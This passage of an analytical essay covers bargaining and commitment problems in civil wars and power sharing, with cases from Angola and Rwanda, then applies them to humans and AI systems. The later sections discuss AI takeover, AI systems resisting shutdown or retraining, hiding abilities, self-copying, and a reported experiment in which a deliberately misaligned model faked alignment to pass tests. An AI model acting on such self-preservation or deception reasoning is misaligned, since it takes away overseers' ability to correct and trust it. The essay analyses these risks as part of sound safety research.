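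The rule assumes that the rising group will later drive the hardest bargain it can. Powell's own condition is stricter, because it lets the declining group keep everything the rising group would not gain by fighting. In the example, the declining group would keep 0.4, so waiting is worth 1.4 and it still fights. If a fight cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, waiting would be worth 1.5 and fighting 1.4, so peace would be possible. In general, Powell finds that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by staying at peace.

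Slow change is much less dangerous. Powell discusses Fearon's model, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each small concession changes their chances of winning a war only slightly, because the next small loss is never worse for the weaker state than a war. They may fight if one concession changes those chances suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Even then, Powell calculates that if war destroyed a fifth of what the states were fighting over, the chances would have to shift by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

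Powell thinks this explains long civil wars better than mistakes about strength do, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts between states "exceedingly rare". Within a country, though, a peace agreement can by itself cause a sudden shift in power, because it usually requires at least one side to give up its army.

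### Why fighters refuse to disarm

The political scientist Barbara Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) reports that negotiations ended 55 percent of wars between states in that period but only 20 percent of civil wars. Walter's book *Committing to Peace* (2002), which covers negotiations up to 1992, finds that 62 percent produced a signed bargain but the parties never carried out almost half of these, so agreeing on terms was not the main difficulty.

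The sides in a civil war have to live in one country under one army, so each must hand over its weapons and territory before it knows whether the other will keep its word. Two states that make peace can withdraw and keep their armies, so if one cheats, the other is in roughly the same position as before.

Disarming in stages doesn't solve the problem. Walter points out that at some stage a group can no longer defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. This resembles the sudden jump in Powell's analysis. Both sides may be in this position at once, which gives each a reason to strike first.

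Robert Mugabe, who led one of the two main guerrilla movements in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), said in 1977 that he would rather have the guerrillas control the army and let the white prime minister, Ian Smith, have every seat in parliament than the reverse. The 1979 settlement put British and Commonwealth soldiers in the camps where his fighters assembled. Mugabe later called this "really vital", because it stopped Rhodesian forces from attacking the camps.

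Walter argues that an outside power can make disarmament safe by promising to protect both sides during the transition. All six wars with such a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the 35 wars without one. That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the parties never held formal talks in 24 of those 35 wars. Among the 11 in which they did, two ended in a settlement.

| Civil wars with formal negotiations, 1940–1990 | Number | Ended in a settlement |
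|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 |
| Without an outside guarantee | 11 | 2 |

The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, support her reasoning. Neither side in those wars had a large organised army of its own, so there was little to disarm.

Six cases are still very few, and some of the successes look doubtful. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement, which Syrian troops enforced, as a success, although most histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. Sudan's 1972 agreement passed her test of lasting five years, but war returned in 1983 after the president dismantled the south's self-government. The agreement's guarantor, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, had lost his throne in 1974.

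Outside powers may also choose to help where peace is already likely. The political scientist Page Fortna later found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases. After accounting for this, she found that their presence cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. Such selection therefore probably doesn't explain all of Walter's result, although peacekeeping clearly fails more often than her six cases suggest.

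A guarantor also has to be credible. According to Walter, this requires an interest of its own in the outcome, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and some visible sign that it will use that force, such as troops stationed where an attack would hit them first. Agreements that gave each side a large share of the new army and government needed less outside protection. In Sudan, Haile Selassie offered only a personal promise, but the southern rebels also got detailed guarantees of regional autonomy.

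*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. In El Salvador, for example, the guerrillas disarmed in 1992 while a few hundred unarmed United Nations observers and police watched, and the war did not resume. The agreement also shrank the army and created a new police force that former guerrillas could join, which gave them some protection of their own.

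### Which terms make peace last

If outside protection is scarce, the terms of an agreement may supply some of the security that is missing. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They asked whether each agreement shared or divided four kinds of power:

- political power, such as seats in the cabinet
- territorial power, such as regional self-government
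- military power, such as places in the army
- economic power, such as control over land or oil income.

The more of these an agreement covered, the longer peace tended to last. Hartzell and Hoddie reason that a group with several sources of power still has some protection if it loses one of them.

Their second study, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), covers 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was more likely to last when the parties carried out those terms in full. This fits Walter's emphasis on what happens after signing, but it is weak evidence that the terms caused the peace, because parties that already intend to keep the peace are more likely to merge their armies, and a group planning another war will probably hold back some of its soldiers.

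South Sudan shows that a peace agreement can include every kind of power sharing and still not prevent more fighting. *South Sudan and the Four Dimensions of Power-Sharing* notes that the agreements of 2005 and 2015 both used all four kinds. The first ended the long war between north and south, but a new war broke out among southern leaders in 2013. Under the second, the rebel leader Riek Machar returned to the capital in April 2016 as first vice president, with more than a thousand of his own troops. By July, his troops were fighting the president's soldiers in the streets.

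Researchers also disagree about what counts as power sharing. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, notes that one study finds only nine cases after civil wars since 1945, while others find more than 30 or more than 50. Some studies count rules that exist only on paper. One database treats Cyprus as a leading example of shared government from 1975 to 2010 because its 1960 constitution reserves posts for Turkish Cypriots, although they have not held those posts for decades and the island has been divided since 1974.

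Separating types of power sharing may give better results. Sambanis describes a common division into three types. Inclusive rules give groups places in central government, dispersive rules give them regional powers, and constraining rules, such as independent courts, limit what any government can do to anyone. Seppälä's *Engineering Democracy?* (2026) compared 155 countries between 1975 and 2015. It found that constraining rules had the most consistent link with better democracy, whether or not a country had recently been at war, and that inclusive rules had no clear benefit.

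The study measures the quality of democracy, so its results don't show which rules prevent violence. Limits on government may be more valuable once peace is secure than in the months when former enemies are deciding whether to disarm, because a court can do little for a group whose opponents control all the guns.

Sambanis also reports research by Nils-Christian Bormann, who found that coalitions of ethnic groups reduced the risk of wars over territory but not of wars over control of the central government. Bormann suggests that sharing office can move a conflict into the government instead of ending it.

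### The danger of letting a rival in

A ruler who gives a rival the defence ministry makes the promise to share power more believable, since the rival can now use soldiers to punish a broken promise. But the rival can also use those soldiers to seize the rest of the state. Meng and colleagues call these the commitment effect and the threat-enhancing effect, and they think most real power-sharing deals produce both.

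The second effect occurred in Chad in 1982. A 1979 agreement had divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among the leaders of three armed groups and promised to merge their forces. The defence minister attacked the government before the merger happened, and won (Paine 2024, *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*).

Paine uses a formal model to show that this danger can stop rulers from sharing power even when they know that refusing will cause a revolt. In a simplified version, control of the state is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and a rival outside the government has a 40 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler. The ruler can then expect 0.5 from a fight. Bringing the rival into government would raise the rival's chance to 70 percent, so from then on the rival would demand at least 0.6, leaving the ruler at most 0.4. The ruler therefore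 does better to refuse and fight.

If the rival could promise to take only 0.4 after joining the government, both sides would gain. The ruler would keep 0.6, and the rival would get more than the 0.3 it could expect from a revolt. Here the excluded group, rather than the ruler, is unable to make a believable promise. Sharing becomes worthwhile in this example only if it raises the rival's chance of winning a fight by less than 20 percentage points, which equals what the two sides together would lose by fighting.

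Rulers in Paine's model sometimes pay money and put off sharing power, at some risk of revolt, as they do in the corrected version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But in Paine's model, the opposition is willing to wait because it expects a later share of power to make it stronger.

Keeping rivals out of power is also dangerous, as Roessler (2011) found in *The Enemy Within*, a study of coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa. Rulers there often removed the allies who had helped them seize power, because those allies were best placed to seize it again. The rulers accepted a greater risk of civil war to reduce the risk of a coup. In the first three years after a purge, the ousted allies and their ethnic groups were 16 times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime.

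Other protections against a coup involve the same trade-off. Some rulers set up rival armed forces, such as a presidential guard, to balance the regular army. In *Trading coups for civil war* (2014), Jonathan Powell finds that African states with more of these forces were more likely to experience civil conflict. He argues that rulers who fear coups weaken their own armies.

Power sharing does not always end in violence. Meng finds that some African rulers made lasting promises by accepting rules that secured their rivals' positions, whereas Roessler assumes that rulers in weak states seldom can. Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, point to governments that began as rebel movements, which are usually very durable. Their leaders had to trust commanders with troops during a long war, and that experience made promises between leaders and commanders more believable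 after victory.

A shared enemy can also help keep a power-sharing bargain intact. Paine (2020), in *The Dictator’s Power‐Sharing Dilemma*, argues that a threat from the mass of the population held ruling coalitions together in Malaysia and South Africa. A rival inside the government has less reason to attempt a coup if it might bring to power someone both sides fear more than they fear each other.

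Rules could in principle enforce a bargain in place of guns, but they are least reliable where institutions are weak, which is where they are needed most. As Paine (2024) explains in *A comment on Powell and formal models of power sharing*, Robert Powell's last work on the subject showed that elites in these settings are likely to block a reform after promising it. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) notes that evidence is still limited for the common belief that legislatures help autocrats make believable promises.

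In 2019 Sudan's generals promised elections within 39 months, but they seized full power in 2021. A new plan for civilian rule required the Rapid Support Forces, a powerful militia, to merge with the army. The army wanted this done in about two years and the militia wanted ten. Each side had good reason to fear the other's timetable, and in April 2023 they went to war.

### Angola, 1991 to 1992

A signed agreement can fail for different reasons, each with a different remedy. Shifting power can cause a war between two sides that would both prefer peace. Some leaders or factions, which the political scientist Stephen Stedman calls spoilers, use violence to wreck a peace they see as a threat to their interests. Weak enforcement makes it easier for a frightened side or a spoiler to start fighting. Angola had all three problems.

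The agreement of May 1991 was meant to end 16 years of war between the MPLA, the ruling party, and UNITA, a rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi. The two armies would disband most of their troops and form a joint force before an election in September 1992. The winner would control a powerful presidency and the country's oil income, and the agreement did not reserve a substantial share of power for the loser.

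The United Nations had only about 350 military observers for a country twice the size of France. The election went ahead even though, by early September, fewer than half of the government's soldiers and about a quarter of UNITA's had demobilised. President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.6 percent of the vote and Savimbi 40.1 percent, which should have led to a second round. Savimbi claimed fraud, although the United Nations judged the election generally free and fair. By the end of October there was heavy fighting in the capital, where government forces and armed civilians killed many UNITA supporters. UNITA soon held most of the countryside.

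The shifting-power explanation fits the timing. UNITA had just learned that it would probably lose the presidency, and it still had most of its army. Once disarmed, it would have had little leverage over a government that controlled the oil. Savimbi was choosing between a fight he might win and a peace in which his position would keep getting worse.

The experience of Mozambique, another former Portuguese colony, suggests that better enforcement might have helped in Angola. Mozambique made peace in October 1992, just as Angola's peace was failing. The United Nations sent more than 6,000 troops and delayed the election by a year so that the two armies could demobilise first. The rebel movement Renamo lost the 1994 vote and accepted the result. Donors had also given it money to become a political party, so it had something to gain from peace even after losing.

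It is harder to blame weak enforcement alone for the failure of Angola's second peace agreement. Walter notes that in 1993 UNITA refused to begin demobilising until a United Nations force of 12,000 was in place. The 1994 agreement brought about 7,000 peacekeepers and gave UNITA ministries and provincial governorships. UNITA still held back its best troops, paid for them by selling diamonds, and was at war again by the end of 1998. The peacekeepers may have been too few, and most had left by then. But Savimbi had now abandoned two agreements with very different terms, which suggests that he would not accept any peace that left someone else in charge. Soldiers killed him in February 2002, and six weeks later UNITA's remaining commanders, who had also nearly lost the war by then, signed a ceasefire.

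### Rwanda, 1993 to 1994

Rwanda's agreement was much more generous to the rebels than Angola's first one. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), whose members were mostly exiles from the Tutsi minority, had invaded from Uganda in 1990. The agreement signed at Arusha, Tanzania, in August 1993 gave the RPF five of 21 cabinet posts, the same number as President Juvénal Habyarimana's party. The RPF would also supply 40 percent of the soldiers and half of the officers in a merged army. Opposition parties would hold most of the other ministries, and the president would lose much of his power.

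These terms reassured the RPF but threatened the hard-liners around Habyarimana, who belonged to the Hutu majority. They stood to lose military commands, jobs and perhaps their protection from prosecution. The terms also left the CDR, an extreme Hutu party, out of the new government. In October 1993 Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi murdered the country's first elected Hutu president, which helped extremists argue that sharing an army with Tutsi was suicidal.

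Robert Powell's model of disputes between states helps explain why such a faction might choose war even if peace is better for its side as a whole. Suppose a settlement would give the government side 0.6 of what is at stake. A war would give it a 60 percent chance of winning everything, but would destroy a fifth of the value. The side as a whole can expect 0.6 from peace and 0.48 from war.

Now suppose that the faction leading the side takes four fifths of its gains. The hard-liners think they have a 30 percent chance of staying in charge under the settlement and a 90 percent chance if their side wins a war. They expect about 0.23 from peace and 0.36 from war, so they will prefer war unless their moderate rivals can credibly promise to compensate them.

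This may explain why a faction would wreck a peace agreement, but it cannot explain why the hard-liners set out to murder hundreds of thousands of civilians. They had spent months training militias, distributing weapons and broadcasting hatred of Tutsi. On 6 April 1994 attackers whose identity is still disputed shot down Habyarimana's plane. Within hours the presidential guard and militias were killing Tutsi and the Hutu politicians who were due to share power, including the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana. At least half a million people died in about 100 days. The RPF resumed the war, and its victory in July ended the genocide.

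The United Nations had sent about 2,500 peacekeepers under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire. On numbers alone they would count as a moderate guarantee in Walter's study, which required at least 500 soldiers, but they had few heavy weapons and narrow orders. In January 1994 an informant told Dallaire that militias were preparing to kill Tutsi and planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Dallaire wanted to seize the militias' weapons, but his superiors in New York refused permission.

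In Walter's account, a small force can deter an attack if everyone believes that harming it will bring in a larger one. In Rwanda, an attack led to a smaller UN force. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April, Belgium withdrew its troops, and two weeks after the killings the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270.

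## Could humans and AI systems make bargains that hold?

Peacekeepers can sometimes protect two armed groups from each other while both disarm. Humans and AI systems would have no neutral outsider to call on, because any guarantor would consist of people, AI systems or both. If the two came into serious conflict, they would need some other reason to trust a bargain.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model to humans and AI systems. The paper concerns misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, that can plan around what others are likely to do. It also assumes that their abilities are roughly at human level, because people could switch off a much weaker system and a much stronger one would have little to lose by fighting. A system's goals here are defined as whatever its behaviour works towards, so the argument does not depend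 on whether the system is conscious.

### Why neither side could judge the other

Fearon showed that two sides can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a fight. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI. Engineers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and familiar weapons may not work, since a biological weapon cannot harm software. The two sides might also reason so differently that the same evidence would not lead them to similar estimates. Some people may refuse to see an AI system as an opponent at all. If a fight would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, people who were certain of winning would demand at least four-fifths of the total. That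 would leave at most a fifth for the AI systems, which would refuse if they thought their chance of winning was better than one in four.

Better testing is the natural remedy, and Goldstein recommends it. But if a system can tell it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic made a misaligned version of its model Claude. During the test, the model decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed every evaluation. Anthropic made this model misaligned on purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary models hide their goals. It does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of alignment, because any misaligned system that recognised the test would have the same reason to behave well.

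Even with perfect information, humans and AI systems would struggle to keep a deal, because the balance of power between them could change quickly. Developers make AI systems more capable by using more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Robert Powell's work on war shows that a large, fast shift in power can lead the declining side to fight before it gets weaker.

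Some of the most likely terms of a bargain would shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI system, and letting a system improve itself would weaken people relative to it. Goldstein likens such terms to control of the Golan Heights, high ground that gives whoever holds it a military advantage, and sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement.

A fight might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and prisoners to protect their own. AI systems may have neither, and their data centres may be inside human cities. This has a mixed effect on the chance of war, because in the bargaining model both sides gain more from settling when a fight would be more destructive.

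Goldstein's remedies include limiting how fast AI systems improve, trading with them, and giving them a place in democratic politics. AI systems might become citizens of existing countries or get their own state, and Goldstein suggests Antarctica as a possible site.

### Why a promise not to shut systems down fails

Salib and Goldstein make a detailed case for trade. They start from present law, under which an AI system is property and its owner may retrain or delete it. A company gains by replacing a misaligned system with one that serves it better, but if the system fights back, everyone else may suffer too. The system has reason to resist because it cannot achieve its goals once the company has deleted it or changed those goals.

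They model this as a game between humans and AI systems, each with two choices. For humans, "attack" means shutting the AI systems down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AI systems, it means permanently taking power from humans. The table below gives the payoffs for each combination of choices.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
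| AI systems leave humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI systems would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

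The exact numbers are illustrative, but their ranking matters. If a surprise attack brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, two peaceful sides would have no reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their model does not show that conflict is the likely result of present law.

The simplest reform would give AI systems a legal right not to be shut down or reprogrammed. Humans could still make them work almost entirely for human ends, or give nearly all of an old system's computing power to a newer one. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the right makes an AI system that obeys better off by 1,500 and humans worse off.

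| | Humans exploit AI systems | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI systems obey | AI 1,500; humans 3,500 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

Now humans exploit the AI systems, which do better by obeying than by fighting. This peace depends on the exploitation, because the systems would gain by attacking if humans left them alone.

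It is also fragile. The right has to be worth more than 1,000 to the AI systems, or they will fight. It must also leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will not choose this outcome. If a one-sided attack is worth 4,000 or less, no right of this kind can meet both conditions and keep the peace.

Even when a bargain would benefit both sides, the AI systems have little reason to believe that humans will honor the right they promise. Whatever the right gives the AI systems would otherwise go to humans, so humans will always be tempted to take it back, as the rich are in Acemoglu and Robinson's model when the threat of revolution is low.

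A contract not to fight would be no better, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the other side's complaint.

### How repeated trade could change the choice

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that the law enforce many small bargains instead of one large one. An AI system that needs computing power for its own purposes might design a vaccine in exchange for it. To make such deals, the system would need private law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights, although they are not people.

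In their example, both sides gain 3 from a trade that both carry out and only 1 if neither does. Without enforcement, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so nobody trades. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and legal costs, each side ends up with 2, so both do better by keeping their word and gaining 3.

A successful attack gains 5,000, but it can happen only once. Trade can continue, and at a gain of 3 per trade, each side has earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades.

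| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI systems trade | AI 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With these rights, each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but to attack if it expects an attack, so the rights make peace possible without guaranteeing it. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein want people to grant the rights while AI systems are still weak. People would be paying for work they could have taken by force, which would be a costly and therefore believable sign that they meant to go on trading.

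The arithmetic leaves out the fact that people usually value future gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would simply mean more trades were needed, but if trades are too infrequent, no number of them is enough. If both sides value next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, they must make at least 176 such trades a year for even an endless series to be worth 5,000 today. A whole economy could easily make that many, so this is a problem mainly for systems that trade rarely or care little about the future.

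A greater weakness is that the prize for attacking never grows in the model. A side that attacks gets 5,000 in total, however much the two have already earned. A real attacker would keep its own earnings and try to seize the other side's. After 1,667 trades, each side would own another 5,001 worth taking. Past profits give neither side a reason to keep the peace, so the gains from future trade and the losses from a war must together outweigh a prize that grows over time. Mohseni objects that the gains from trade could vanish as AI systems stop needing what people offer.

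Some evidence suggests that trade makes peace more likely among people. One review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these cases involved a side whose abilities might multiply within a few years. Close trading partners have also fought, as Britain and Germany did in 1914.

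### Is property safe without the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise gives a reason to doubt that private law rights are enough. In their theory, the poor cannot rely on economic promises without political power. The poor in the worked example already own property and earn an income from it, but they still prefer to revolt when they get the chance. Nineteenth-century British workers could own property, make contracts and sue, although employment law favoured their masters. They sold their labour to the propertied classes, and many still demanded the vote.

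Salib and Goldstein can answer that a trade is safer than a transfer. A ruler who stops paying a transfer saves money, but one who stops trading also loses what the trade brought in. They point out that American courts enforce contracts for noncitizen immigrants and foreign companies, though neither can vote in federal elections. Few governments tax such outsiders so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the business would disappear.

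They make no strong prediction about whether AI systems should have political rights. If politics is mainly a contest over public spending, giving AI systems the vote would be another sacrifice that humans might later reverse. If politics also determines contract and property law, a hostile parliament could take away the other rights of AI systems that have no vote. Goldstein's paper on war is more favourable to a political role for AI systems, because democracies seldom fight one another. That record comes from human democracies, and it doesn't show how to count votes when a voter can copy itself.

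The comparison with foreigners is weaker than it looks, because foreigners have protections besides trade. Their governments can retaliate, and investors can often take their money elsewhere. An AI system runs on machines that people own and supply with electricity. It could escape by copying itself to other computers, but that is one of the things people most want to prevent.

Even with those protections, foreigners are not always safe. In 1972 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, expelled tens of thousands of South Asians, many of whom held British passports. His government took over their businesses, although the economy depended on them.

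One of Salib and Goldstein's examples also counts against relying on trade alone. They quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, a Catholic court that seized the entire wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they could be unable to collect a debt if the borrower was arrested. Portugal lost trade, but the Inquisition gained the merchants' property, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

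The game treats humans as one player, but most people might gain from trade with AI systems while a particular company or ministry gained more by seizing what those systems owned. Before Parliament took control of its money, the English Crown similarly defaulted on lenders it needed.

Besides the vote, independent courts and constitutional limits can provide such protection by restraining a government, especially if powerful people rely on them. AI systems' property would be safer if the same laws and judges protected human investors, because a government that ignored an AI system's contract would alarm everyone else with a contract. A government could more easily cancel separate rules for AI systems quietly.

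### Which rights Salib and Goldstein would withhold

Salib and Goldstein oppose three other rights for AI systems because they think these would make people less safe.

| Right | Why they oppose it |
|---|---|
| To improve themselves | A sudden gain in power could give humans a reason to cancel every other right |
| To reproduce freely | Copying is quick, so AI systems could soon outnumber people and coordinate against them |
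| To full privacy | Systems could develop dangerous abilities in secret, and neither side could judge the other's strength |

They would also attach duties to any rights that AI systems received. For example, a system might have to report how it used its computing power, and the law could forbid it to buy weapons or political influence. Fines would depend on how much a breach helped the system become impossible to control, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone.

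These limits address the danger of shifting power, but they make the bargain less attractive to AI systems. Greater ability would help a system achieve almost any goal, so a ban on self-improvement would take away something it had reason to want. The systems would also have to let people inspect their plans, without being able to check whether a government was preparing to cancel their rights.

### How each side could break its word

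If people granted AI systems private law rights while they could still switch every system off, they would not be committing themselves to much, because they could easily take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein present this as a reassurance. They argue that if an AI system did something terrifying, people would probably unite against sharing the world with such systems, and AI rights "would not likely stand in the way". But AI systems would be most likely to lose their rights in a public panic, when they would need them most.

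The danger reverses if AI systems become stronger. Property lets a system acquire chips, allies and influence, which could eventually let it ignore the courts that once protected it. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could delay a conflict but make it worse. They still favour granting rights to moderately powerful systems because, in their model, conflict would otherwise begin almost at once. But if people could keep such a system under control for decades, giving it property might create a danger that did not exist before.

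Paine found the same difficulty with armed rivals whom dictators bring into government. If AI systems had the resources to make human promises to them believable, those resources would also give people reason to fear that the systems would break their own promises.

Both sides can foresee this. People who expected to lose much of their strength might shut down even a system that had kept every agreement. A system that expected to be shut down would have a reason to hide its abilities or attack first, which would make people even more suspicious.

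Goldstein's cap on improvement would help with both dangers if someone could enforce it on every developer. Salib and Goldstein add that people could maintain their ability to harm AI systems. An off switch that sometimes failed would still make it risky for an AI system to attack. People could also prepare an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after a takeover, which might harm the AI systems far more than it harmed people. An AI system might try to stop people from building either one, because both would weaken it.

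### Legal freedom as a reason not to deceive

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues for similar rights as a way to reduce deception. He expects misaligned AI agents to appear before any of them is strong enough to take over. If people can retrain or delete such a system, it has reason to pretend it shares their goals. Closer monitoring may catch some deception, but it also rewards systems that deceive more skilfully. A system that could legally own property and pursue its goals openly would have less to hide.

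Barnett's example is an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it were about as capable as a human, it would risk being deactivated for stealing them. If it could earn money and buy them, it would probably get more paperclips by working honestly. Barnett also thinks people would lose little from the policy if AI systems turned out to be well aligned, because the systems could give their income to people.

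A commenter on the essay argued that a misaligned system has a reason to cheat no matter what the law allows. A system forbidden to own property may look for a way around the ban, and one allowed to own it may get even more paperclips by secretly starting a pandemic, since AI systems do not get sick. The commenter imagined a system that could double its wealth through such a crime, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If it lost everything when caught, it would still end up with 1.2 times its wealth on average. It would lose wealth on average only if the chance of getting caught were above 50 percent.

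Barnett answered that people also have conflicting goals, yet institutions usually give them reason to cooperate. The commenter thought this overlooked most people's strong desire to fit in with those around them, which a powerful AI system might not share. Both have a point. Legal freedom removes a motive for deception in systems that can get most of what they want within the law. It does little to restrain other systems unless people can catch and punish them, so it cannot replace monitoring, and Barnett recommends using both.

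*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a simple model to compare what an AI system gains by cooperating with what it gains by seizing control. Suppose the system values the current period of operation at 1 and each later period at 0.99 times the one before, and that people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period. Cooperation is then worth about 50. Seizing control is worth 99 minus any losses from the takeover, so the system would seize control unless those losses were more than about 49.

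If people could credibly reduce the risk of shutdown to 0.1 percent, cooperation would be worth about 91 to the system, and the prospect of losing just over 8 in a takeover would be enough to deter it. A believable promise not to shut systems down would therefore be valuable, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that people can make one.

Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds, which makes rebellion look far too attractive for a system of moderate power. If an attempt had only an even chance of success and failure left the system with nothing, rebelling would be worth at most 49.5, slightly less than cooperating, even with the original risk of shutdown.

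### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Two essays on the online forum LessWrong propose more limited bargains. *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) is about deals with early AI systems that secretly work against their developers. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026) favours giving AI systems what they want when people would give up little by doing so. In either case, a developer might offer a system money or computing power to use for its own goals, perhaps in return for honest work or for revealing that it is misaligned.

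In Saklakov's model, a system certain it could take over without losing anything would cooperate only if people almost doubled what it gained in every period, while a system with an even chance of failure would cooperate without any added benefit. Offering benefits in return for cooperation therefore looks most promising when AI systems are not yet confident of winning and want things that people can easily supply.

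Such deals face the same problem that made the poor in the franchise model distrust promises of money. Once a system has revealed its goals, the developer has what it wanted and may retrain or delete the system instead of keeping its promise. Reputation might help, because a developer that kept its word to one model would give later models a reason to accept similar offers. But developers choose much of what later models learn, so those models would have trouble checking whether the developer had kept its word.

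Safety tests make this harder still, because a model that suspects it is being tested cannot easily tell a real offer from a fake one designed to expose misaligned systems. If developers regularly make false offers to test their models, the models may not believe real ones. Independent trustees could hold the payment from the start, so that the developer could not keep it.

### Devices that bind the stronger side

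Holding a payment in trust is one of several ways to make a promise harder to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how such methods could help the United States convince rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states, and so keep them from attacking first. Bargains between humans and AI systems would raise the same difficulty, since a party that may soon be overwhelmingly strong would have to convince others now that it will hold back later.

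A government can show good intentions more convincingly by putting down a deposit that it loses only if it attacks than by spending money. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive government. It would spend 3 on looking peaceful if this prevented an attack and let it collect the 10 later. A peaceful government would spend the same amount, so rivals could not tell the two apart. A deposit of at least 10 would be more convincing because losing it would cancel out what the aggressive government gained by attacking.

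| Device | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Voters and allies punish a government that breaks it | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Escrow | An outside party holds money or computer chips and keeps or destroys them after an attack | The state may grow too rich to miss the deposit, or may take it back by force |
| Active shields | Built-in limits let weapons fire only in response to an attack | Rivals must be sure that the state has no unrestricted weapons |
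| Automatic degradation | An attack triggers the loss of the attacker's own key assets | A false alarm could be disastrous, and the state could build new systems without the trigger |

Patell and Guest also warn that a government's intentions may change. New leaders may want different things, and the same leaders may become more aggressive once victory looks easy. The problem could be worse with AI systems, because people can retrain a system after it has made an agreement, and a system may help build a successor that never agreed to it.

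Escrow is the easiest of these devices to adapt. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them after an attack. In a bargain with AI systems, trustees in several countries could hold chips that the systems were free to use. No single government could then cut the systems off, but the trustees could withdraw the chips if the systems broke the terms.

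Such an arrangement would give each side some protection without either having to trust the other completely. But people would still run the trusts, so AI systems would have to believe that the host countries would not all turn against them together. People would also have to believe that the systems had no secret supply of chips elsewhere.

Patell and Guest think credible restraint is very difficult if rivals are certain that the United States will dominate them and wants to. It is more feasible if they are unsure, because a modest reassurance may be enough to stop them from attacking. That reassurance may also need to last only until the balance of power changes again, as South Africa's coalition guarantee needed to last only a few years. The same uncertainty could help an early bargain between humans and AI systems. However, chips held in trust would restrain an AI system only until it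 could make or take enough of its own.

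## What happens to the weaker side when its cooperation is no longer needed?

People would have little leverage over AI systems that could make and run their own chips, because those systems would need very little from them. Ordinary people could lose leverage over governments and companies even sooner, while a few people still controlled the AI, because those organisations could use it to replace workers and soldiers. The groups that won the vote in the past could strike, riot, refuse to fight or help a party win an election. If AI makes most of these actions harmless to rulers, people who already have a share of power may struggle to keep it.

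### Why rulers needed ordinary people

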